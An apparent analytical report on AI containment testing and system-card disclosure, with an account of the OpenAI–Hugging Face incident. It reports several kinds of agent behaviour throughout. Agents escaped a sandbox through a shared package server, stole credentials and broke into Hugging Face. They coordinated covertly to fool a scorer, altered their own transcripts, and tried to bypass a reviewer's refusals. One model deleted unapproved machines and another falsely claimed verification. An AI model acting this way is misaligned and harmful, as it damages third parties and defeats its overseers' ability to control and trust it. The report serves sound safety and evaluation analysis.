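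Futurism reported that a simulated user gave the instruction and that the model was an earlier version. It also wrote that the model developed its internet exploit "after breaking free", which follows the confusing order of Anthropic's account. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* matches Anthropic's description most closely, because it identifies the publication of the exploit details as the incident.

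### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, lists no escape test in its table of contents, but it describes related behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. When one user asked Sol to keep a job running, it searched hidden stores of credentials and copied some to another machine without permission.

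OpenAI published direct tests of containment two months later in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its risk framework. The card contains scores for both Astra and Sol.

#### Breaking sandbox components

Sandbox Bench is an internal OpenAI benchmark with 22 capture-the-flag challenges. Each gives the model the source code of a piece of software and an isolated environment in which to attack it. The targets are five runtimes, which execute programs; fourteen parsers, which read files in particular formats; and three egress proxies, which control the traffic leaving a sandbox. OpenAI modelled the targets on software used in its internal systems.

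OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets: four runtimes, five parsers and one proxy. Sol succeeded on one runtime. All but one of the weaknesses were zero-days, flaws not yet known to the people responsible for fixing them. The benchmark goes further than SandboxEscapeBench in this respect.

A captured flag shows that Astra could break one component in an isolated test, not that it could escape from OpenAI's complete sandbox. OpenAI says that its security does not depend on these components, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines provide further barriers around them. OpenAI uses the benchmark to decide which components to strengthen first. It is sensibly withholding the names of the affected software while the flaws are being fixed, but this prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

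OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised it for safety but gave it no hints about where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It gained higher privileges on the hardened operating system within 12 hours.

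OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the browser attack "escaped the sandbox". This sandbox is the browser's barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, not the environment containing Astra. The operating-system result may be more relevant to containment, since a container shares its host's kernel. But it was an attack on an assigned target in a laboratory, and OpenAI does not present it as an escape from a container.

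#### Leaving a second flag within reach

To test propensity, OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. It placed a second flag in each task's surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. Getting this flag also took substantial work. The design resembles Anthropic's Siren test.

At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI reports no such attacks by Astra, which solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Both models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI developed the test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train Astra on similar traps.

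The contrast with Sol is large, but OpenAI does not give the number of runs alongside these rates. A solve rate of 1.3% implies at least 75 runs. With exactly 75, observing no attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, though more runs would narrow that range. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and does not establish that Astra would respect other boundaries.

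OpenAI also used another model to read both systems' reasoning, and found that it often discussed how the exercise had been set up. Astra's reasoning about the setup mostly concerned whether its task was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered whether the second flag was a trap. Suspicion alone evidently did not stop Sol from attacking, but it makes the results harder to apply to ordinary work.

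#### Refusals, warnings and real work

When an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, asks to run certain commands outside its sandbox, a second model reviews the request and can block it. In one test, OpenAI started each run just after the reviewer had refused a request and watched what the agent did next. Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, usually by repeating a similar request. In 0.3% of cases, it exploited gaps that OpenAI had left in the reviewer's configuration. Astra did not try to bypass the reviewer.

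Astra did less well when the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as a message denying access. It looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that other safeguards would probably have stopped many of the attempts. The result still makes the zeros in the other tests less reassuring, because it shows that Astra's restraint depended on the kind of barrier.

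OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex and generated new responses from both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for credential searches, even though Astra had fewer flags overall.

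These replays began with real work, which makes them more representative than a planted trap. But a model simulated the tools' responses, and in 9.6% of the runs Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. Even a low rate of misbehavior can also be a serious problem when agents perform a very large number of tasks.

#### Outside tests in the Astra card

AISI tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, much as in the misconfigured tests that Anthropic disclosed in July. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra's simulated actions included creating false identities and trying to insert malicious code into open-source projects.

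This complicates OpenAI's finding that Astra never attacked the planted services. A clear rule made a large difference, and a model that avoids one forbidden place may enter another if the rule is vague. Astra had no access to a real network in AISI's test, and other AI models simulated every tool response. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and OpenAI reports that AISI was still investigating how much this had influenced Astra's behaviour.

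OpenAI also hired or invited outsiders to test the model's hacking skills. Irregular, an AI security company, found that Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets, although it broke into many less protected ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a more direct escape test of the earlier model. The company gave Sol a sandboxed runtime and told it to run code outside the sandbox. Sol found its first lead in the runtime's source code, and Irregular reports a vulnerability that allowed an escape.

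### The published details side by side

The table compares the o1 incident and the staged test of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's two most relevant tests of Astra. A high success rate on Sandbox Bench means that a model is skilled at breaking components, while a high rate for the planted second flag means that it often attacks something it should leave alone.

| | o1-preview on a broken task | Mythos Preview told to escape | Astra on Sandbox Bench | Astra with a second flag planted |
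|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Model version | Research version of o1-preview | Earlier internal version | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Instruction | Retrieve a flag from another container | Escape and message the researcher | Break into the target and retrieve its flag | Solve a hard hacking task, with no permission to attack the infrastructure |
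| Environment | Test network with a misconfigured host | Sandbox with access to a few services | Isolated copies of software like that in OpenAI's systems | Hacking tasks with bait in the surrounding infrastructure |
| Number of runs | One described | Not given | 22 challenges; attempts at each not given | Not given |
| Success rate | Not given | Not given; one escape described | Astra 10 of 22; Sol 1 of 22 | Attacks on the bait: Astra 0%; Sol 55.4% |
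| Safeguards | No added safety training | Not specified for the test; weights held on a separate system | Not specified for the test | Production cybersecurity safeguards off |
| Outside check | None described for the incident | Separate escape tests by an unnamed tester | None described for the benchmark; Irregular ran other hacking tests | Different, simulated test by AISI |

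## What a system card can and cannot establish about containment

Anthropic reports that an early version of Mythos Preview got out of its test sandbox. A reader can conclude from this one success that this version could leave that environment, even if every later attempt failed. But the conclusion doesn't extend to the finished model, which had further training, or to a sandbox with different software and network rules.

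A report that a model did not escape is much weaker evidence. The model may be unable to escape, or it might escape once in a thousand attempts. It may never have tried, or it may have held back because it suspected a test. The value of a clean result depends first on the number of runs, and a short calculation gives the most a reader can infer from it.

### What a run of clean results can prove

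Suppose a model escapes in an unknown share p of its runs, and no run affects any other. The chance that one run ends without an escape is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs all end without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who has seen no escapes wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

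(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 100 clean runs, the bound is 3/100, or 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%). If the developer then uses the agent 10,000 times, it should expect 300 escapes at a 3% escape rate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the 100 clean runs do not rule out 3%.

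| Clean runs in the test | Upper bound on the escape rate | Expected escapes in 10,000 later uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Small tests are especially poor at detecting rare events. If a model escapes once in 1,000 runs on average, a tester has a 90% chance of seeing no escapes in 100 runs, but 10,000 later uses would produce about ten. If it escapes once in 10,000 runs, the tester has a 99% chance of seeing no escapes, but there is a 63% chance of at least one in 10,000 later uses.

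Containment failures can be so rare that a small sample of test runs would probably miss them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. A random sample of 100 of those runs would have had a better than 99% chance of including none of the six.

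### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that later use resembles the test. Tests of AI agents often meet neither condition.

Developers usually repeat the same tasks, so 100 runs might be five attempts at each of 20 scenarios. If a model always behaves the same way in a scenario, the repeats add no information. The tester then has 20 observations instead of 100, and the upper bound rises from 3% to about 14%. Real incidents cluster like this. Four of the six runs Anthropic found came from a single test, and the model attacked the same company in all four.

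Runs can also influence one another. In OpenAI's research environment, agents in separate runs left notes for each other on the shared package server. In July, one agent found credentials and posted them there, which OpenAI says made them available to agents in later tests. When agents can share what they find, one discovery can lead to many escapes, and the escape rate measured before the discovery is no longer a useful guide to the rate after it.

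The escape rate also depends on the instructions. In AISI's simulated tests, a more explicit rule stopped nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could be more prone to go beyond what users wanted when its instructions emphasised persistence. A developer that tests without that emphasis may therefore measure a lower escape rate than its own staff later see.

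The length of test runs also matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives results for ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, with limits of two and six hours per attempt. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If a developer has 100 two-hour runs without an escape, and the chance of escape is the same every hour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5% per hour. That would allow a 40% chance of escape over a 34-hour run. The risk may be even higher, because an agent can build on what it learned in earlier hours. OpenAI calls its capability results a "lower bound" and warns that longer runs, more training or a different harness could bring out more capability.

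The tested model may differ from the one that later runs. Anthropic says its results for Mythos Preview come from the final version with its safeguards, unless the card states otherwise. A clean result for that version would have been no evidence about earlier versions, which caused nearly all of the serious incidents.

The sandbox may also differ from the one tested, and more runs don't solve this problem. A developer that runs an agent 30,000 times in one well-sealed sandbox learns almost nothing about how often its engineers, or a contractor's, will leave a connection open in the next one.

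### The details missing from the cards

Even the simplest form of the rule requires the number of runs, which is missing for both Mythos Preview's staged escape and OpenAI's test with a planted second flag. Without that number, "no attacks" could mean none in 50 runs or in 5,000.

Readers also need to know which runs the developer discarded, and OpenAI sometimes reports this. In the GPT-5.6 card, it reports that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because of infrastructure problems. Its account of ExploitGym is less helpful for judging containment. A model gets credit on that test only if it retrieves the flag and a judging agent confirms that it used the intended weakness. OpenAI reports the rate of intended solutions but not how many flags models reached in other ways. Some of those runs might have involved an unrelated flaw in the target,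 and others the test environment. OpenAI is right to exclude them when measuring skill at a particular kind of attack, but they may be the most interesting runs for judging containment.

System cards often give few details about the test environment. OpenAI describes the setting for its capture-the-flag tests as a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a harness for running commands. It calls ExploitGym's remote target "restricted" but does not describe the network rules, the package server or the credentials that many runs shared. In the same card, OpenAI is much more specific about a test of AI research skills, listing the graphics processor, the five-hour limit, the internet access and the stored datasets. These details affect the score, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to include them. Readers need equally precise details about the possible routes out of the sandbox to assess containment.

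A system card's summary of outside tests can omit relevant findings. OpenAI's summary of Irregular's work on Sol mentions flaws in a database system and a mobile operating system, but not the flaw that allowed an escape from a sandboxed runtime. OpenAI may have chosen the examples it thought most serious, and Irregular published the omitted finding itself, but someone who read only the card would have missed the outside finding closest to a sandbox escape.

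Evidence about containment can also appear where few readers would look for it. In a section about whether Sol would sabotage safety research, OpenAI reports that AISI saw the model try to cheat in 12% of samples from AISI's cybersecurity tests. In one impossible task, Sol used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an external service, which triggered a security alert at AISI. OpenAI does not say whether Sol had permission to use the service, so readers can't tell whether this was an escape or a misuse of access that the test allowed.

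Incidents that a company is still investigating are harder to handle. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026, the same day the company identified its first three incidents. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. A company has good reason to confirm what happened and warn the victims before it publishes details, but it could still say in the card that it is investigating an incident in its test environments, and update the card when it knows more.

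Developers can reasonably defend some omissions. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal report, which contained further details that might help attackers. The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding the names of unpatched software or the exact conditions that trigger an alarm, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of attempts, the time limit, or whether a test had internet access.

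Developers can also point out that their cards contain unflattering episodes. OpenAI reports that a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, Sol edited a research draft to claim that it had verified an equation when it knew it had not. OpenAI also reports that AISI found ways around its cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. A company interested only in looking good would not have published these episodes, but OpenAI chose which ones to include, so readers cannot use them to work out how often similar incidents happened.

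### Models that suspect a test

Even a complete description of the test runs may not show how a model behaves outside them, because the model may be able to recognise that it is in a test and adjust what it does. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless during an evaluation and act differently afterwards.

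Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Apollo found that Sol mentioned it in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol's lower figure could mean that it was less suspicious or just that it mentioned its suspicions less often.

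A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly and found no drop in its accuracy. But according to News Anyway, OpenAI's card describes Astra as able to underperform strategically in adversarial settings without being detected. This does not show that Astra did underperform in OpenAI's containment tests.

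OpenAI points out that a model may also behave more carelessly if it wrongly believes its environment is simulated. This is a particular danger in hacking exercises, where the instructions often describe a fictional company and a simulated network. If the network is real, a model that thinks it is in a test may do things it would otherwise avoid.

Evaluation awareness could make the measured escape rate too low or too high, so a developer can't correct for it by raising its estimate. Adding runs doesn't help either, because 30,000 runs in which a model suspected a test would precisely measure only how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

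More realistic tests are a partial answer. OpenAI found that Sol reasoned very little about tests or grading when it replayed real ChatGPT conversations and its employees' coding work with the model. Sol did so much more in some artificial tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks. But in the coding replays, another model simulates the tools, so an agent has no real boundary to cross. These replays can reveal an attempt to get around a restriction, but not whether the restriction would have held.

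### Risks that arise before release

A model may work as an agent inside the company for weeks before the developer publishes its system card. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February and dated the card 7 April, six weeks later. Any damage to Anthropic's internal systems during those weeks would have happened before the card came out, however thorough the tests it reported.

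Training carries similar risks because developers now train models on tasks in sandboxes. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get internet access through the package server and failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. Their success came a month before OpenAI published anything about GPT-5.6's safety, and tests of a finished model would have come too late to prevent it.

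Some models never reach the stage when developers normally write a system card. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to a research model for internal use, comparable in scale to Sol. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved an internal research model that the company did not plan to release. If developers describe only the models they sell, outsiders may not learn about an equally capable internal model until something goes wrong.

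The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that tests before release remain necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It wants more emphasis on gradual deployment, live monitoring, and incident handling. UK AISI has suggested testing at several points in a model's life, including when a model in training surpasses the best earlier model and when a developer gives a deployed model important new tools. Apollo Research argues for independent assessment of training runs. It accepts that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders can, but thinks specialists who work with several companies could become better at recognising deception.

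### Three cards compared with later disclosures

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June. On the same day, according to its later technical report, agents in an ExploitGym test took control of the package server in its research environment. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not need to stop.

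On 5 July, after the server had failed, OpenAI's responders found that agents had obtained administrator-level control. They took the server offline and tightened access to it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

OpenAI published the full GPT-5.6 card on 9 July. It includes ExploitGym scores for the new models but does not mention the takeover of the server. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the wider incident on 21 July.

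The card could not have included the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to the attack until 19 July. But its responders had known about the server takeover for four days when the card came out. OpenAI has since said that the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised the importance of the agents' messages to one another. The scores in the card may also have come from different runs, and the research model caused most of the later trouble. These points make a deliberate omission less likely, but the takeover was still relevant to the card because agents working on a benchmark in it had just broken into a shared part of the test environment.

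Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A system card depends on the same internal communication, so if the people who write it don't hear about an incident, or don't learn why it matters, readers won't either.

#### Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, it quoted the system card's assessment that the model was "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". In July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7 had broken into a real company's systems in four runs of one cybersecurity test. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

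Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had supplied the test environment, knew about the mistake until July, so no earlier card could have reported it. If Anthropic had published a full specification of the test in April, it would have been wrong about the most important fact. More detail in a card is therefore useful only if someone has checked that the environment matches its description.

In all four bad runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued the attack. These runs do not refute a verdict as general as "largely well-aligned", but they show that the verdict offers little support for a claim about containment.

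#### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 included two benchmarks for finding software vulnerabilities, CyberGym and ExploitBench. Anthropic says most of its environments for such tests have no internet connection. The model's incident happened in a different exercise, again supplied by Irregular, that was connected to the internet. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

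Even a complete and accurate account of the two benchmarks would have left out the environment that failed. System cards mostly cover tests with scores worth publishing, but a model can escape from any environment in which it runs. To assess containment, a reader would need information about all of those environments, including any whose results nobody intends to publish.

In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It considered the behaviour more serious than any similar behaviour described in its earlier cards. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one to its pre-release tests, which should help catch a repeat of these incidents, but it expects that other gaps remain.

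### Standards for reporting tests

Some of these omissions would be easier to spot if developers followed a common reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes one for evaluations of chemical and biological dangers. A reviewer gives a model report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest. The designers built on an earlier checklist and tried their scoring on existing reports. They wanted the standard to be rigorous enough to be useful but practical enough for developers to follow.

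A companion paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares the standard with three reports that developers published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. The purpose of the comparison was to find changes that would help readers and to learn which criteria developers might struggle to meet.

STREAM's first version does not cover containment. A developer could get full marks for its biological tests and publish nothing about the sandbox in which it ran a hacking agent. The same grading method would suit escape tests, but someone would have to write new criteria. These could require developers to report the number of attempts, including discarded ones; the exact model version and its active safeguards; the instructions about what was out of bounds; and the limits on tokens and time. They could also require developers to list network connections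 and shared services, say who checked them and when, and disclose any known incident in the same environment. Developers could publish most of this without helping attackers, and show the sensitive parts to an outside reviewer.

A standard for system cards would still need to cover facts that emerge after publication. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems during a test in January. It had published that model's card in February. Developers already revise their cards for smaller reasons. Anthropic corrected typing errors in the Mythos Preview card a day after publication, and OpenAI updated some charts in its GPT-5.6 material on 27 June. Anthropic now plans to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly outside its system cards, with set criteria for what it reports and when.

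## The Hugging Face incident: a test environment that failed in use

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software, not testing its sandbox, and the sandbox failed during the measurement. The incident therefore shows how one company's containment performed in ordinary use, including how its staff responded to warnings.

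Most of the evidence comes from two documents published in August. OpenAI described the security failure and its causes in a technical report. METR wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It covers what the agents did and why.

### ExploitGym and its impossible tasks

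The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that academic researchers designed with feedback and model access from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each task supplies an input that triggers a known flaw in a piece of software. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack, for example by reading a forbidden file or running its own code. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The researchers varied the security protections on each target to measure their effect. The two best models in the published results were Claude Mythos Preview, which solved 157 tasks (17%), and GPT-5.5, which solved 120 (13%).

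Some of the tasks have no solution. A real flaw may give an attacker nothing useful, and the designers could not always tell which flaws were like this. METR reports the designers' estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. In its own tests, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%).

These figures are hard to reconcile. Even the lower estimate implies about 270 impossible tasks, so models must have correctly answered at least 70 of them. The models may have obtained the flag without using the intended flaw. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a judging agent that checks for this, but METR understands that the July runs had no such check. The designers' estimate may also be too high.

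### How OpenAI hosted the test

OpenAI gave each run its own container and no direct internet access. Agents installed software through the shared package server, and many had the same credentials for it. OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers. It also gave some agents much larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, to measure the most the models could do. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for several days.

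An agent with an impossible task so had days to look for another way to pass, and the package server was one of the few things it could reach. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join these discussions.

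### From the first signs to disclosure

The table gives the main events, with dates in UTC, mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known stray file to the package server |
| 8–13 May | Agents in training runs try to get missing files through the server and begin leaving notes for one another |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
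| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic; responders discover the takeover |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
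| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

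The alert on 27 June was an early chance to stop the agents. Responders saw that agents in the ExploitGym run were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why staff thought the run could continue. Staff may have expected suspicious activity from a hacking test and taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. The agents kept control of the server for another week, until their traffic brought it down.

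After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the server and erased the agents' messages. It stopped giving new runs the shared credentials, blocked the functions that agents had abused, and restricted the requests they could make. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Agents succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the server came online, and the cybersecurity tests had been paused for part of that time. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, roughly three hours before the agents got out.

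The agents got out by misusing the package server, a shared service that linked the sandbox to the outside. They then used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to extend their access. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

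OpenAI's containment did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this cannot have been a deliberate response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders finally found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents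 had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had taken them.

### How the agents behaved

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. METR estimates that about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

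OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Agents that found the board may already have been more inclined to break rules, since many found it while looking for a way to cheat. Even so, a test of isolated agents could not have measured how readily they would join an attack that other agents had started.

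#### Trying to fool the scorer

The agents' main goal was to learn the workings of the scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt has passed. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They thought records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face might help them get past this check.

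METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so searching for the intended answer would have made little sense.

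The check the agents expected apparently did not exist. METR believes they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was therefore an attempt to get around a check that OpenAI had not installed, so keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

#### Working together

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they divided up the work and developed rules for sharing it. One agent with a large budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts, because the results might help others. One agent reasoned that it had little left to gain from its own task and agreed to end its run early for the group.

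OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. It had taught its models to collaborate through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to use improvised channels when that tool was unavailable. It had also sometimes accidentally rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over one of the training runs used to produce the research model. The model had also trained during the weeks when agents were exchanging notes on the old server, which may help explain why its agents started a new board so soon after OpenAI erased the messages.

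#### Knowing that it was out of bounds

Earlier cases left more doubt about whether models would knowingly go outside their task. When o1-preview used a misconfigured service to get its flag, it may not have distinguished that service from its target. In July, the agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and METR found that they often recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another argued that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were already attacking.

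Ethical concerns occasionally changed the agents' behavior. One agent refused to join the attack. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

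The incident shows that many of the agents would knowingly exceed the limits of a hacking task without anyone telling them to. Because they had been told to hack something, we can't infer from their behaviour how often the same models would attack other companies during ordinary office work.

#### Transcripts as evidence

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The researchers did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. Their counts of messages and board users came largely from simple text searches and are more reliable than their percentages for motives, which they did not have time to check carefully.

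The agents had also altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The changes METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. But METR could not rule out subtler changes. If agents can alter the record of their own actions, a clean transcript is weaker evidence that nothing happened, and investigators need other records that the agents cannot reach.

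OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI had supplied the transcripts. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither document makes this clear.

### What changed between July and August

OpenAI's account of 21 July did not include several facts that some of its staff already knew. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and some gaps were unavoidable because it had learned of its part in the incident only the day before.

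The July statement described a "highly isolated environment" in which agents could install packages only through an internal server. It did not mention that agents had taken over that server in June, that staff had let the run continue after an alert, or that OpenAI had restarted testing two days after discovering the takeover. The August report shows that the environment had already failed more than once before the models broke out, but a reader of the July statement could have concluded that they had broken a secure sandbox without warning.

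OpenAI also wrote in July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity in OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already detected the attack, stopped it and announced it publicly. The August report gives this order of events and adds that OpenAI did not at first connect its alert to Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. In July, it called the model "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that it might soon become a product. A week later, the company clarified that the model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. The August report adds that OpenAI had trained the model for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities.

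OpenAI changed its account of the agents' motive less. In July it said they were trying to steal test solutions, and in its August report it still described them as looking for solutions online. METR, which had access to OpenAI's transcripts, concluded that information about the scorer mattered more to the agents than solutions did. METR's account fits the agents' own reasoning better, though many agents wanted both.

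### A preventable failure or an outgrown sandbox?

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. What the system permitted supports the view that the incident was mainly a failure of configuration and response. OpenAI connected thousands of runs to one server and gave many of them the same credentials. Agents had reached the internet through that server in May. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June and removed the connection before starting another, the agents could not have used it to attack Hugging Face in July.

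OpenAI eventually removed the package server from its research environment. It had some reason not to do this earlier, since it acknowledged that its strict new controls would slow research. But after an administrator-level takeover, the risk of a third escape mattered much more than slower testing.

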